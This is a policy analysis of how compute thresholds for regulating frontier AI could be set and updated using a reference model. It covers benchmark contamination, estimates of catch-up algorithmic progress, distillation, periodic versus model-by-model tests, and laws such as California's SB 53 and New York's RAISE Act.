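Private or newly written questions are the most direct protection against contamination, but people have to do a lot of work to write and check them. Even for grade-school mathematics, Zhang, Da and colleagues started with 2,108 problems to get 1,205 usable ones. DeepSWE's reference solutions average 668 lines of added code, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Small private tests also give imprecise scores. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private. If a model solves half of 76 pass-or-fail tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its score is about 11 percentage points either way.

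New questions also go out of date. Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's tasks from scratch, and VentureBeat covered the benchmark in May 2026. By November, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 points lower on modified versions of 89 of the tasks than on the originals, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 16 points lower. Familiarity with the originals is a plausible explanation, though the modified tasks may also be harder. Keeping questions secret does not fully solve the problem, because testing a closed model requires sending them to a company's servers. *BAITBENCH* (2026) adds that developers can learn about a hidden test by submitting models to it repeatedly, so a regulator would have to limit attempts.

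Giving every model equal preparation corrects for differences in how much they were trained for the test task. It requires suitable practice data, which many newer benchmarks lack, and permission to fine-tune closed models, which some companies do not readily give. A regulator could demand access, but fine-tuning a reference model trained with 10^26 FLOP would cost far more than fine-tuning the small models in these studies. The choice of practice data can also distort the result. Wang and Heckel found that one model's score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on which data they used. Their method needs only one example with an answer, and changing that example moved the score by less than a point. However, it trains on the test questions, without the answers, so a regulator would need separate questions for the final score.

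Independent testing stops developers from choosing favourable conditions or reporting only their best results. But it requires skilled staff, who have to check the tests as well as the models. In its review of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had five engineers examine each suspect task. The engineers judged 34% of the benchmark broken, while a separate review using AI agents put the figure at 27%. Outside testers may also know less than the developer about how to get the best performance from a model, which would make candidates look too weak and keep the threshold too high. A regulator could let developers propose test settings and then try those settings on both the candidate and the reference model.

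Retesting the reference model alongside each candidate removes errors that affect both equally, such as a faulty task or a change in software. Retesting is fairly cheap as long as the old model remains available. It does not remove contamination that affects only newer models, so the regulator would still need new questions. Modern tools may also raise the reference model's score above the level lawmakers had in mind, and the threshold would rise with it. Testing both models with the old tools would avoid that, but could understate what a candidate built for newer tools can do.

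## How the choice of reference model moves the threshold

A regulator that retests the reference model every time still has to choose that model. It can keep one model permanently or replace it as AI improves. The reference can be a single model or an average of several, its weights can be open or closed, and its developer may have trained it efficiently or wastefully. Researchers disagree most about how quickly models trained with less compute catch up with a reference. Their estimates of how much the threshold falls in a year range from threefold to sixtyfold, depending on who measures and where they start.

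### Fixed and moving references

A fixed reference model suits a law about a known danger. If lawmakers decide that models at a certain level of capability can cause severe harm, they need to know how little compute it now takes to reach that level. *The Closing Window* argues along these lines that a threshold must come down once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it.

A moving reference, such as the best model at the time, suits a law meant to monitor whoever is ahead, including for dangers nobody has identified yet. California's similarity clause fixed its reference by date. The export rule uses a moving reference, as does the EU's AI Act on the straightforward reading.

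With a moving reference, the level to be matched gets harder while better methods make every level cheaper. Each year the threshold is multiplied by:

```
yearly factor = 10^(r / k) / g
```

- r is the number of points by which the reference's score rises in a year (zero for a fixed reference).
- k is the number of points gained from ten times as much compute.
- g is the factor by which the compute needed for a given score falls in a year.

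Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If k is 10, gaining 14 points with unchanged methods takes about 25 times as much compute. If g is 6, the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the threshold rises about fourfold a year. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the threshold would roughly keep pace with them. If g is above 25, the threshold falls even though the reference model keeps improving.

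A law could also use the best model from a year earlier, which would give the regulator time to test it. On the same figures, the threshold would be about 25 times lower than one based on the current best model, but it would rise or fall at the same rate.

### How fast cheaper models catch up

For a fixed reference, only g matters. Scher tried to measure it in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Scher distinguishes catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability level that somebody has already reached, from the contribution of better methods at the frontier. Catch-up may be faster because later developers can copy methods, train on a stronger model's outputs and know that the goal is achievable.

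Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks, for models from 2023 to 2025. For levels five points apart on the index, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached each level with successively less training compute, as in the direct check in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Scher trusts this method more than that paper's main one, which estimated k from 12 models.

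| Score level | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70-fold |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2-fold |
| 60 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 6-fold |

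The median of all 12 levels with a usable line is 16-fold a year. Scher also calculated a weighted mean on a logarithmic scale and got 57-fold. This mean gave less weight to the lowest levels and none to levels of 50 or above. Scher's overall estimate for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

The extreme rates are based on little data. The two models at 50 points came out five weeks apart, and the second used only about 7% less compute. Extending that line to a full year gives the twofold fall. The line at 45 points starts with xAI's Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week later and reached the same level with an estimated tenth or so of the compute, but Scher acknowledges that methods did not improve that much in a week. Leaving out one model at a time gives rates from 3,300-fold to 208,000-fold at 45 points, and from 50-fold to 320-fold at 25 points.

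Such outliers raise the weighted mean but hardly affect the median. Without the 45-point level, the weighted mean drops from 57 to about 25, while the median stays near 16. Epoch AI also prefers the median, and says results like 30,000-fold make it trust the method less.

Errors in the compute figures matter too, because the method selects the model with the least compute at each level. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200-fold, largely because Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute for a couple of models. A regulator using the same method would have to check the compute figure for every model it selects.

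### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, argued that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were responsible for the result. Many people think their developers made up for inefficient methods by using enormous amounts of compute. Later models can beat them with less compute without being much more efficient than the best models from the earlier date. Shah wanted one estimate for catching up with Llama or Grok and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

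Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted mean fell to 44-fold. Scher also pointed to the levels from 30 to 40 points, where neither model affected the line and compute still fell 17- to 26-fold a year. Shah conceded that the claim was wrong, but still thought the mean had changed a lot given that only two models were removed.

Shah's other objections still hold. The rates vary enormously with choices that should not matter much. When Scher included Grok 4 and other models with less certain compute estimates, the rates at the four highest levels were all above 100 million. Newer models may also have been trained more towards benchmarks and had more exposure to the questions.

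A further difficulty is that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, beat Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, but generated about seven times as much text on the tests. Scher considers this a minor problem for laws about severe harm, since running a model costs little compared with what many attackers could spend. Shah thinks the cost of use matters for the tasks that make models economically valuable today.

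Both still consider threefold a year too slow for catch-up. That figure is close to the loss-based estimates and to others that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects, including a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But the highest rates are hard to believe over longer periods. A rate of tenfold a year would imply that DeepSeek-V3 was a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and Epoch AI finds that implausible. A rate of sixtyfold a year would imply a gain of more than 40 billion times over six years.

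### What happened to the forecasts

Scher and Shah each made a checkable forecast of the least training compute used by any model to reach a score of 65 on the Intelligence Index by September 29, 2026. They started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 in September 2025 and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

| | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% range (FLOP) | Fall in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
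| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20-fold |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 | 13-fold |

Nobody can settle the forecasts as written, because Artificial Analysis retired that version of the index in December 2025. The best models scored 53 on the September 2026 version, according to Artificial Analysis, so no model reached 65 with any amount of compute. Scores also aren't comparable across versions. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 43 on version 4.0 (Doubleword, *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*), 32 on version 4.1.1 (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.6 35B A3B vs MiMo-V2-Flash*), and 19 on version 4.3 (Artificial Analysis, *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs Qwen3.6 35B A3B*).

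Epoch AI's index allows a rough check. Its entry *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* gives the starting model 144 points, and its entry *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* gives the same score to a much smaller model that Alibaba released in February 2026. Neither entry gives the Alibaba model's training compute, but the model is about the same size as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Scher put at 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and both use about 3 billion parameters for each token. If the Alibaba model took about as much compute to train, the compute needed to match DeepSeek's model fell fivefold in five months. If it took twice as much, the fall was still 2.4-fold, whereas a rate of threefold a year would give a 1.6-fold fall.

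Under the first assumption, the least compute needed for a match by the deadline was at most 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That figure is above both central forecasts but within both ranges. However, the smaller model tied with the larger model on one of the four tests that Epoch AI lists for both, and trailed on the other three.

The true minimum may have been much lower. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a base model that predicts text as well as the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a successor to V3.2. Magic's model took about 50 times less compute than V4 Pro's base version and around half as much as GPT-3, or roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. If post-training could bring it up to the level of V3.2-Exp, the minimum would be slightly below Scher's central forecast. This is a guess, because Magic measured text prediction and not the finished model's score.

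### Three rates, three thresholds

The table starts from a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and applies each rate for one year. The moving reference rises by 14 points, and k is 10.

| Yearly fall in compute | Threshold with a fixed reference (FLOP) | Threshold with a moving reference (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^26 |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^25 |

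The three developers in the first worked example planned runs of 6 × 10^24, 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the reference model stays fixed, the threefold rate covers only the largest run, the 16-fold rate covers the two larger runs and narrowly misses the smallest, and the 60-fold rate covers all three. At the earlier price of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, a run just large enough to be covered would cost about $23 million at the threefold rate, $4.4 million at the 16-fold rate and $1.2 million at the 60-fold rate.

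After two years, the thresholds at the lowest and highest rates would be 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, a 400-fold difference. The lower threshold would cover training runs costing about $20,000. A legislature should therefore not write a schedule based on any of these rates into law. It could have a regulator remeasure the threshold and use a rate only to adjust it between measurements. Even then, a threshold left unadjusted for six months would be 1.7 times too high at the threefold rate and almost eight times too high at the 60-fold rate.

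### Efficient and wasteful references

The threshold formula uses only the reference model's score, so wasteful training does not change the threshold. GPT-4.5 may be a wasteful reference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that GPT-5 outperforms it on a range of benchmarks and probably took less compute to train.

Waste does matter if the regulator sets the threshold by dividing the reference's training compute by an estimated rate. In an invented example, two models have the same score, but one took 10^26 FLOP to train and the other 2 × 10^25. A year later, a new model matches both with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The measured fall in compute is 25-fold from the wasteful model and fivefold from the efficient one. Dividing the efficient model's compute by 25 gives a threshold of 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is five times too low, while dividing the wasteful model's compute by five gives 2 × 10^25,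 which is five times too high. Shah's objection therefore matters in practice, even though Llama and Grok turned out not to explain most of Scher's result. A regulator can avoid the error by measuring the fall from the most efficient model that had reached the reference's score by the starting date.

Models with similar scores can differ greatly in size. In *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Willison (2026) notes that this 27-billion-parameter model scored one point below a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters. The difference in training compute is smaller than these sizes suggest, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. But a rule based on the least compute needed to match the reference model will often select a small model, and small models have typical weaknesses. In *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5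 level intelligence* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 on medium effort with an overall score of 42, but scored −42 against GPT-5's −10 on a test of factual knowledge that penalises invented answers. Artificial Analysis links this gap to model size.

### Open or closed, one or several

An open reference model is one whose weights anyone can download. It suits a law based on what is already available to everyone, as the export rule was, and it lets a developer check the regulator's results. A closed reference is better when the most capable models are closed and the law is meant to track them.

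For a moving reference, using the best open model instead of the best closed one lowers the threshold substantially. The US government's evaluators put two leading Chinese open models about six and eight months behind American ones. At 14 points a year, that is a gap of 7 to 9 points, which would make the threshold five to nine times lower. The gap may be shrinking. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, found that with each generation, open models have taken half as long as in the previous one to catch up with the first closed model.

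Averaging several models makes the reference less dependent on one model's unusual strengths or one noisy score. If each score has an independent error of 2 points, the threshold is typically off by a factor of 1.6 with a single reference model and 1.3 with an average of four. But a model included in the average can score below it and so fail to match the reference. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 was 2 points behind GPT-6 Astra, so with no margin it would not have matched the average of the two.

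The regulator should average the reference models' scores, not their training compute. If three reference models took 2 × 10^25, 3 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, their mean training compute would be 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, mostly because of the largest training run. That mean doesn't measure how much compute a new model would need today to match the reference.

### Distilled candidates

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a stronger "teacher". Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Whether 97% counts as a match depends on the margin the definition allows. Epoch AI also lists using stronger models' outputs as one of three main ways developers with little compute can improve their efficiency.

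One view is that a distilled model trained with little compute shows that the capability now takes little compute, because someone who wants to misuse it needs only enough to train the distilled model. Scher sees no principled reason to leave distilled models out of a catch-up estimate, because developers will by default use existing models to train new ones.

The opposing view is that the student needs little compute only because somebody else has already used far more to train the teacher. A developer with the same compute but no teacher could not get the same result, yet a threshold based on the student would cover that developer. The teacher's owner can also restrict access to it until its weights are public. And if only the student's compute counts, a company can train a large model, distil it and release a copy that appears to have taken very little compute.

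In an invented example, training the teacher takes 10^26 FLOP, generating its outputs takes 4 × 10^24, and training a student that matches the reference takes 10^24. Matching the reference without a teacher takes a minimum of 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| What counts towards the student | Student's total (FLOP) | Threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Its training and the teacher's outputs | 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 |
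| Both, and the teacher's training | 1.05 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 |

In the last row, the student model no longer sets the threshold, and its developer is still covered. But anyone who fine-tunes a small model on a few thousand answers from a leading chatbot would also be covered, unless the law sets a minimum like the export rule's tenth of training operations. According to Epoch AI, policies typically count only the compute used to train the student model. Unlike the revoked US executive order, the EU's AI Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data.

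Both views are right about different developers, so a regulator could set two thresholds. In the example, the threshold would be 10^24 FLOP for developers that train on a stronger model's outputs, counting only their own training, and 2 × 10^25 FLOP for everyone else. Developers would have to disclose where their training data came from, and the law would have to define distillation narrowly. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, for instance, learned from five specialist versions of its own base model, according to *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs*. A rule that excluded every distilled model would have excluded this one, which is the starting point of Scher's and Shah's forecasts.

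### Keeping the reference available

A reference model has to remain available for testing after its developer stops offering it commercially. Companies withdraw closed models when newer ones replace them, and this already disrupts testing. Alibaba Cloud reports that the official grader for one benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was no longer available, so it used a different Claude model. Artificial Analysis has twice had to replace a Google model that it used for grading. For another test, it chose an open Alibaba model to play the customer, partly so that the same version would remain available.

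Open weights largely solve this problem. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V3.2* marks the model as deprecated, but eight companies still offer it and anyone can download it under a permissive licence. The regulator can keep its own copy and control the settings. The model's published size also makes its training compute easier to estimate, which helps the regulator set the first threshold or measure how far the required compute has fallen.

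If lawmakers want to use a closed model as the reference, they could require its developer to deposit the weights with a secure government laboratory and disclose the training compute. The laboratory would also need the software and hardware to run the model years later. It could test several open models alongside the reference and record how far above or below it each one scores. If the reference later became unusable, the laboratory could run those open models on a new test to estimate how the reference would have scored, though less exactly than by running the reference itself.

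## Whether the rule becomes capability-based regulation

A laboratory can tell whether a newer model is as capable as the reference model by storing the reference and testing the two side by side. Critics can fairly ask why the law then needs a compute threshold. If officials can measure capability, they could attach legal duties to it directly, and a count of operations would only be the test result expressed in different units.

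The complaint that the rule becomes capability-based regulation is true of only some versions. A regulator that uses test results to set a single compute threshold for the whole industry is still regulating by compute, but one that tests every new model and decides each case on the result is regulating capability, even if the statute calls the rule a compute threshold.

### The case against effective compute

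Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 against basing regulation on effective compute, the quantity that a reference-model rule holds fixed. They reasoned that effective compute tracks risk only as well as the performance measure it is based on. If that measure is loss, effective compute is about as good a guide to risk as raw compute. If it is a benchmark, effective compute has the benchmark's faults. They also worry that officials will mistake a figure that combines compute and capability for a complete measure of risk and skip a proper risk assessment.

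The other objections are practical. Nobody can calculate a model's effective compute before training it, and forecasts of performance are unreliable. Outsiders need more confidential information to check effective compute than to check raw compute, and publishing both figures would reveal how efficient a developer's methods are. If the measure is a set of tests, a developer can choose favourable ones or build a model that does badly on the tests.

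The table gives part of their first-pass ranking of possible metrics.

| Feature | Training compute | Capability evaluations | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium | Medium |
| Difficulty of circumvention | High | Low to medium | Medium |
| Measurable before development | Yes | No | No |
| Externally verifiable | High | Medium | Medium |
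| Correlation with cost | High | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Frequency of updates required | Medium | Medium | Low to medium |

Effective compute correlates better with risk than raw compute does and needs fewer updates, but it is worse on every feature that makes compute easy to administer. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend it for companies' internal use and advise regulators against it for now. They still call it highly promising, and suggest that a standard version, perhaps based on an agreed set of benchmarks, could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance.

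### One number or a verdict on each model

The two ways of using a match give different legal tests:

```
periodic test:         covered if C ≥ T(t)
model-by-model test:   covered if S ≥ R − m
```

C is the developer's training compute and S is its model's measured score. As before, T(t) is the published threshold, R is the reference score and m is the margin.

Suppose the published threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Here are four invented developers:

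| Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Matches the reference? | Covered under a periodic test? | Covered under a model-by-model test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 2 × 10^25 | yes | yes | yes |
| Wasteful | 3 × 10^25 | no | yes | no |
| Unusually efficient | 8 × 10^24 | yes | no | yes |
| Small | 10^24 | no | no | no |

The periodic version is a compute threshold, as the wasteful developer's case shows. That developer has legal duties even though its model falls short of the reference model, and a better test of its model would not remove them. The efficient developer has no such duties for now, but once the regulator learns of its model, the next published threshold will fall to 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

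Most of Heim and Koessler's practical objections concern measuring each developer's own model, which a periodic test doesn't require. A developer compares its planned compute with a published figure, without calculating its effective compute. Heim and Koessler's first objection still applies in full, because a poor measure would make the published figure unreliable.

Their own advice on updating thresholds is close to a periodic test. They want officials to consider, at least every couple of months, whether algorithmic progress and other changes in risk justify a new threshold. This leaves more room for judgement than an automatic formula would.

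### Where the three legal texts fall

SB 1047's similarity clause can be read as a compute threshold or as a capability threshold. It covered a model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as the 2024 reference. The qualifying amount of compute could be a single figure for everyone, which nobody had calculated, or it could depend on each developer's forecast for its own model. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* calls the clause a capabilities-based threshold, but also considers how an agency might set the qualifying amount of compute for a given year.

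Note 2 of the export rule is a periodic test because it compared an exporter's compute with one figure, N, for all exporters. The preamble's wording compared how powerful two models were, which would have made the note a model-by-model test.

The EU's AI Act combines a compute threshold with judgments about individual models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but the Commission can designate a smaller model, and a provider can argue that a larger one poses no systemic risk. If the Commission used its power to amend the threshold to keep up with the compute needed to match a reference model, the presumption would work as a periodic test.

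In practice, whether a rule regulates compute or capability also depends on who does the calculation. Suppose two developers each plan to use 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the law requires them to decide whether that is enough to match the reference model. Each will base its answer on its own training runs, which it knows best. The more efficient developer will conclude that the law covers it, and the other will conclude that it doesn't. Because the same compute leads to opposite answers, the rule has become a capability test based on forecasts, and developers have a reason to make those forecasts pessimistic. A published compute threshold would give both developers the same answer.

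### What survives of compute's advantages

Compute thresholds are attractive mainly because developers can count compute and know the count in advance, outsiders can verify it, and the thresholds spare small developers.

Under a periodic test, developers still only have to count compute, but this is getting harder under every compute rule. Epoch AI, in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, notes that the usual sum of pretraining and post-training compute leaves out the compute used to build reward models, which grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about a quarter as much as pretraining. A model-by-model test avoids these accounting problems because it doesn't require a compute count, but it introduces the problems of testing.

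Developers can know in advance whether a model will be covered only if the law specifies which threshold applies. Suppose a company begins a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the threshold is 10^25, and the regulator lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^24 before the run ends. Applying the threshold in force when training began would protect the company. It would also give developers a reason to keep adding post-training to an old base model, so the law might apply the current threshold to each major release. Until a model exists, its developer can only forecast the result of a model-by-model test.

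Under a periodic test, a cloud company can still confirm a developer's compute, and the regulator also has to verify the compute and scores of the few models that set the threshold. Under a model-by-model test, the regulator needs access to every model that might match the reference model.

Neither design reliably spares small developers when the reference model is fixed. Under a periodic test, the compute threshold falls until small companies can afford to cross it. A model-by-model test can burden them more, because even a developer with very little compute may have to pay for tests to show that its model is less capable than the reference.

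### Smaller developers and the frontier

Even a fixed threshold covers more models each year as compute budgets grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total compute available for AI, estimated the share that would go to training, and divided that share among models of different sizes using patterns from 2017 to 2023. When they wrote, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26.

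| Threshold | Models covered by the end of 2028, median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 | 45 to 148 |

These are counts of models, and one company may have trained several. The medians imply about 84 models between the two thresholds. In the data Kumar and Manning used, each tenfold range of model sizes received roughly ten times as much total compute as the range below it, so each range contains a similar number of models. If that pattern holds, lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would raise the total to about 250. The true figure is probably higher, because the database they used includes only notable models and misses many small ones.

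A threshold tied to the largest training run avoids this growth. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a law covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far would capture 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. The regulator would have a steady workload and could set the threshold without testing any model. It would need to know the compute of the largest run, which it could learn through a duty to notify.

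A threshold set relative to the largest training runs rises with spending, so it does not track a fixed level of capability. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, a relative threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP reaches 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. A threshold tied to a fixed reference model falls to 1.1 × 10^25 over the same period if the compute required to match that model drops threefold a year. The two thresholds then differ by a factor of more than 200, and the relative one no longer covers most of the models that match the original reference. A single company's unusually large run would also raise the relative threshold and exempt competitors whose models had not changed.

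### Compute first, tests second

Heim and Koessler think the debate over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds is misguided, because the two serve different purposes. They would use raw compute to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models, and then use the test results to decide which safeguards those models need. In general, they would let a crude measure trigger only cheap or reversible duties, and reserve expensive and lasting ones for more precise measures. For example, a developer might have to protect a model against theft during training, but be allowed to relax those precautions if tests showed the model was harmless.

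Other areas of law use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks, without a prior finding that they are dangerous.

The compute threshold in this two-stage system reduces the number of models that need capability tests. Suppose developers release 300 general models in a year and 30 exceed the threshold. The regulator tests 20 smaller models to keep the threshold up to date, and the 30 larger ones undergo full dangerous-capability evaluations. That makes 50 models to test instead of 300. The drawback is that a capable model below the threshold may go unnoticed until the next update.

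Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, makes the same argument on behalf of startups. It predicts that requiring dangerous-capability tests for every new model would ruin many startups and waste effort on models that nobody expects to be dangerous. It calls SB 1047's similarity clause "a bit of a fudge" but says fudges are sometimes necessary.

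The Transformer article also relied on the observation that the most capable language models had consistently used the most compute. McCandlish's figures for Claude make that less certain and support updating the threshold by testing what smaller models can do. The article itself envisioned a slowly rising threshold and set aside how to deal with dangerous capabilities once smaller models have them.

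### Regulating capability openly

One argument for regulating capability directly is that compute, capability and risk are only loosely linked. The Institute for Law & AI warns that definitions built on several layers of proxies are especially likely to drift from their purpose. A capability-based definition does not go out of date when training methods improve. It would also cover developers who train highly capable models with little compute, and exempt those who use a lot of compute to train weaker ones.

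Another argument for stating the required capability in the statute is that it would expose the decisions behind the threshold to debate. A threshold such as 2 × 10^25 FLOP depends on decisions about which subjects count, how much each weighs and how wide the margin is, but the number alone does not show those decisions. In the earlier example with mathematics, coding and biology, changing the rule for combining the subjects moved the threshold 40-fold with no change in the test results. A periodic test could offer much of the same openness if the regulator had to publish its measure, margin and calculations along with the number.

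Epoch AI raises a more serious problem with periodic updates, which is that different kinds of training now add very different amounts of capability per operation. It argues that officials could just revise the number periodically if better pretraining were the only change. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which had extra training in reasoning and more time to think. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions and o1 scored 77%, although the extra training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. The comparison is a best guess because Epoch AI is not certain that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o.

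A reference-model rule partly answers this objection, because a regulator that tests finished models will see the gains from reasoning training and lower the compute threshold. But no single threshold can fit every developer. Two developers may each use 10^25 FLOP and produce models of very different ability if one uses almost all of it for pretraining and the other uses half for reinforcement learning. The more developers' training methods differ, the more often a threshold set by periodic testing will cover the wrong models.

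Measurement is also the main weakness of rules explicitly based on capability. The 2023 US executive order had both compute thresholds and a capability-based definition, which covered models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". The Institute for Law & AI notes that nobody can judge whether a model meets this definition as objectively as they can measure the size of a dataset, and that a capability rule generally can't apply until after training. It would still be sensible to use measured capability for decisions about release, and compute for duties that must begin early.

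*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024) rejects compute as a trigger but doesn't propose a capability trigger instead. It argues that companies already want to cut the cost of compute, and a threshold gives them another reason to use less. Raising the threshold as the frontier advances would cover only the largest companies, while smaller ones would soon reach the same capability with less compute. Keeping it at 10^26 would eventually cover much of the industry as compute got cheaper. The proposal is to keep reporting duties for the largest runs and otherwise rely on existing law, voluntary technical standards and better guidance on testing.

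A falling threshold would cover the smaller companies that a rising one misses, but it would increase the burden on the industry unless the duties are light.

### Plain numbers and company size

California and New York have chosen a simpler approach. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition does not require comparing the model with a reference model.

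Under SB 53, any developer of a frontier model must publish a basic report when it releases one and report serious safety incidents. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses dangerous levels of capability, and what safeguards follow. SB 53 is thus a two-stage system in which the developer sets the capability thresholds for the second stage.

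The revenue test directly exempts small developers from the heavier duties, and would do so even if the compute threshold fell to 10^24 FLOP. But it exempts a small company even if its model matches the most dangerous ones. The legislature recognised this risk in its findings, where it anticipated that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day require further legislation.

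The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer each year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The Attorney General could not have extended the definition to developers with few resources or those well behind the frontier, however dangerous their models. By September, amendments had replaced this power with an annual report to the legislature and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, according to the committee's later analysis.

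The first report is due by January 1, 2027. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A published number based on periodic tests would meet all three criteria far better than a model-by-model test. But the department must also aim to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier", and a fixed reference would eventually cover models well behind the frontier. A moving reference or a threshold tied to the largest run would fit that aim better.

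Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the annual review as a response to "scope creep", in which growing budgets push more models over the compute threshold. McCandlish's figures suggest that the threshold already has the opposite problem of missing capable models. A Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP is not a frontier model under SB 53, so the law doesn't require a release report for it, however capable it is.

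New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed an amendment to it in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test as California. The state had previously defined a large developer by compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. From 2028, a new state office will issue annual reports that can recommend changes to the law.

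The Frontier Act in the House and Anthropic's proposal also rely on plain numbers, which are easier to apply than a reference-model rule. But when the numbers no longer fit, someone has to notice and a legislature has to act.

### Who may change the number

The Institute for Law & AI examines what would happen if Congress passed a law like the May 2024 version of SB 1047. Unless the statute explicitly told an agency to set the qualifying amount of compute each year, a developer could challenge any number the agency published. The agency would have a weaker defence than it had before *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended the doctrine that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

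Naming the reference model in the statute might help if the Supreme Court limits how much policymaking Congress can hand to agencies, as some commentators expect. Justice Gorsuch proposed in a 2019 dissent that Congress should make the policy decisions and leave agencies only the details. A law that fixed the reference model, the measure and the margin would leave the agency mostly with calculation, and with much less to decide than if the law told it to choose a suitable number.

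Changing the number is also slow. A US agency normally has to publish a proposed change, take comments, respond to them and wait before the change takes effect. This can take from several months to several years, and White House review of major rules typically adds several months. By then, the new number could already be several times too high. Congress could use the statute to shorten the procedure, or write the formula into law so that the agency only had to announce the result.

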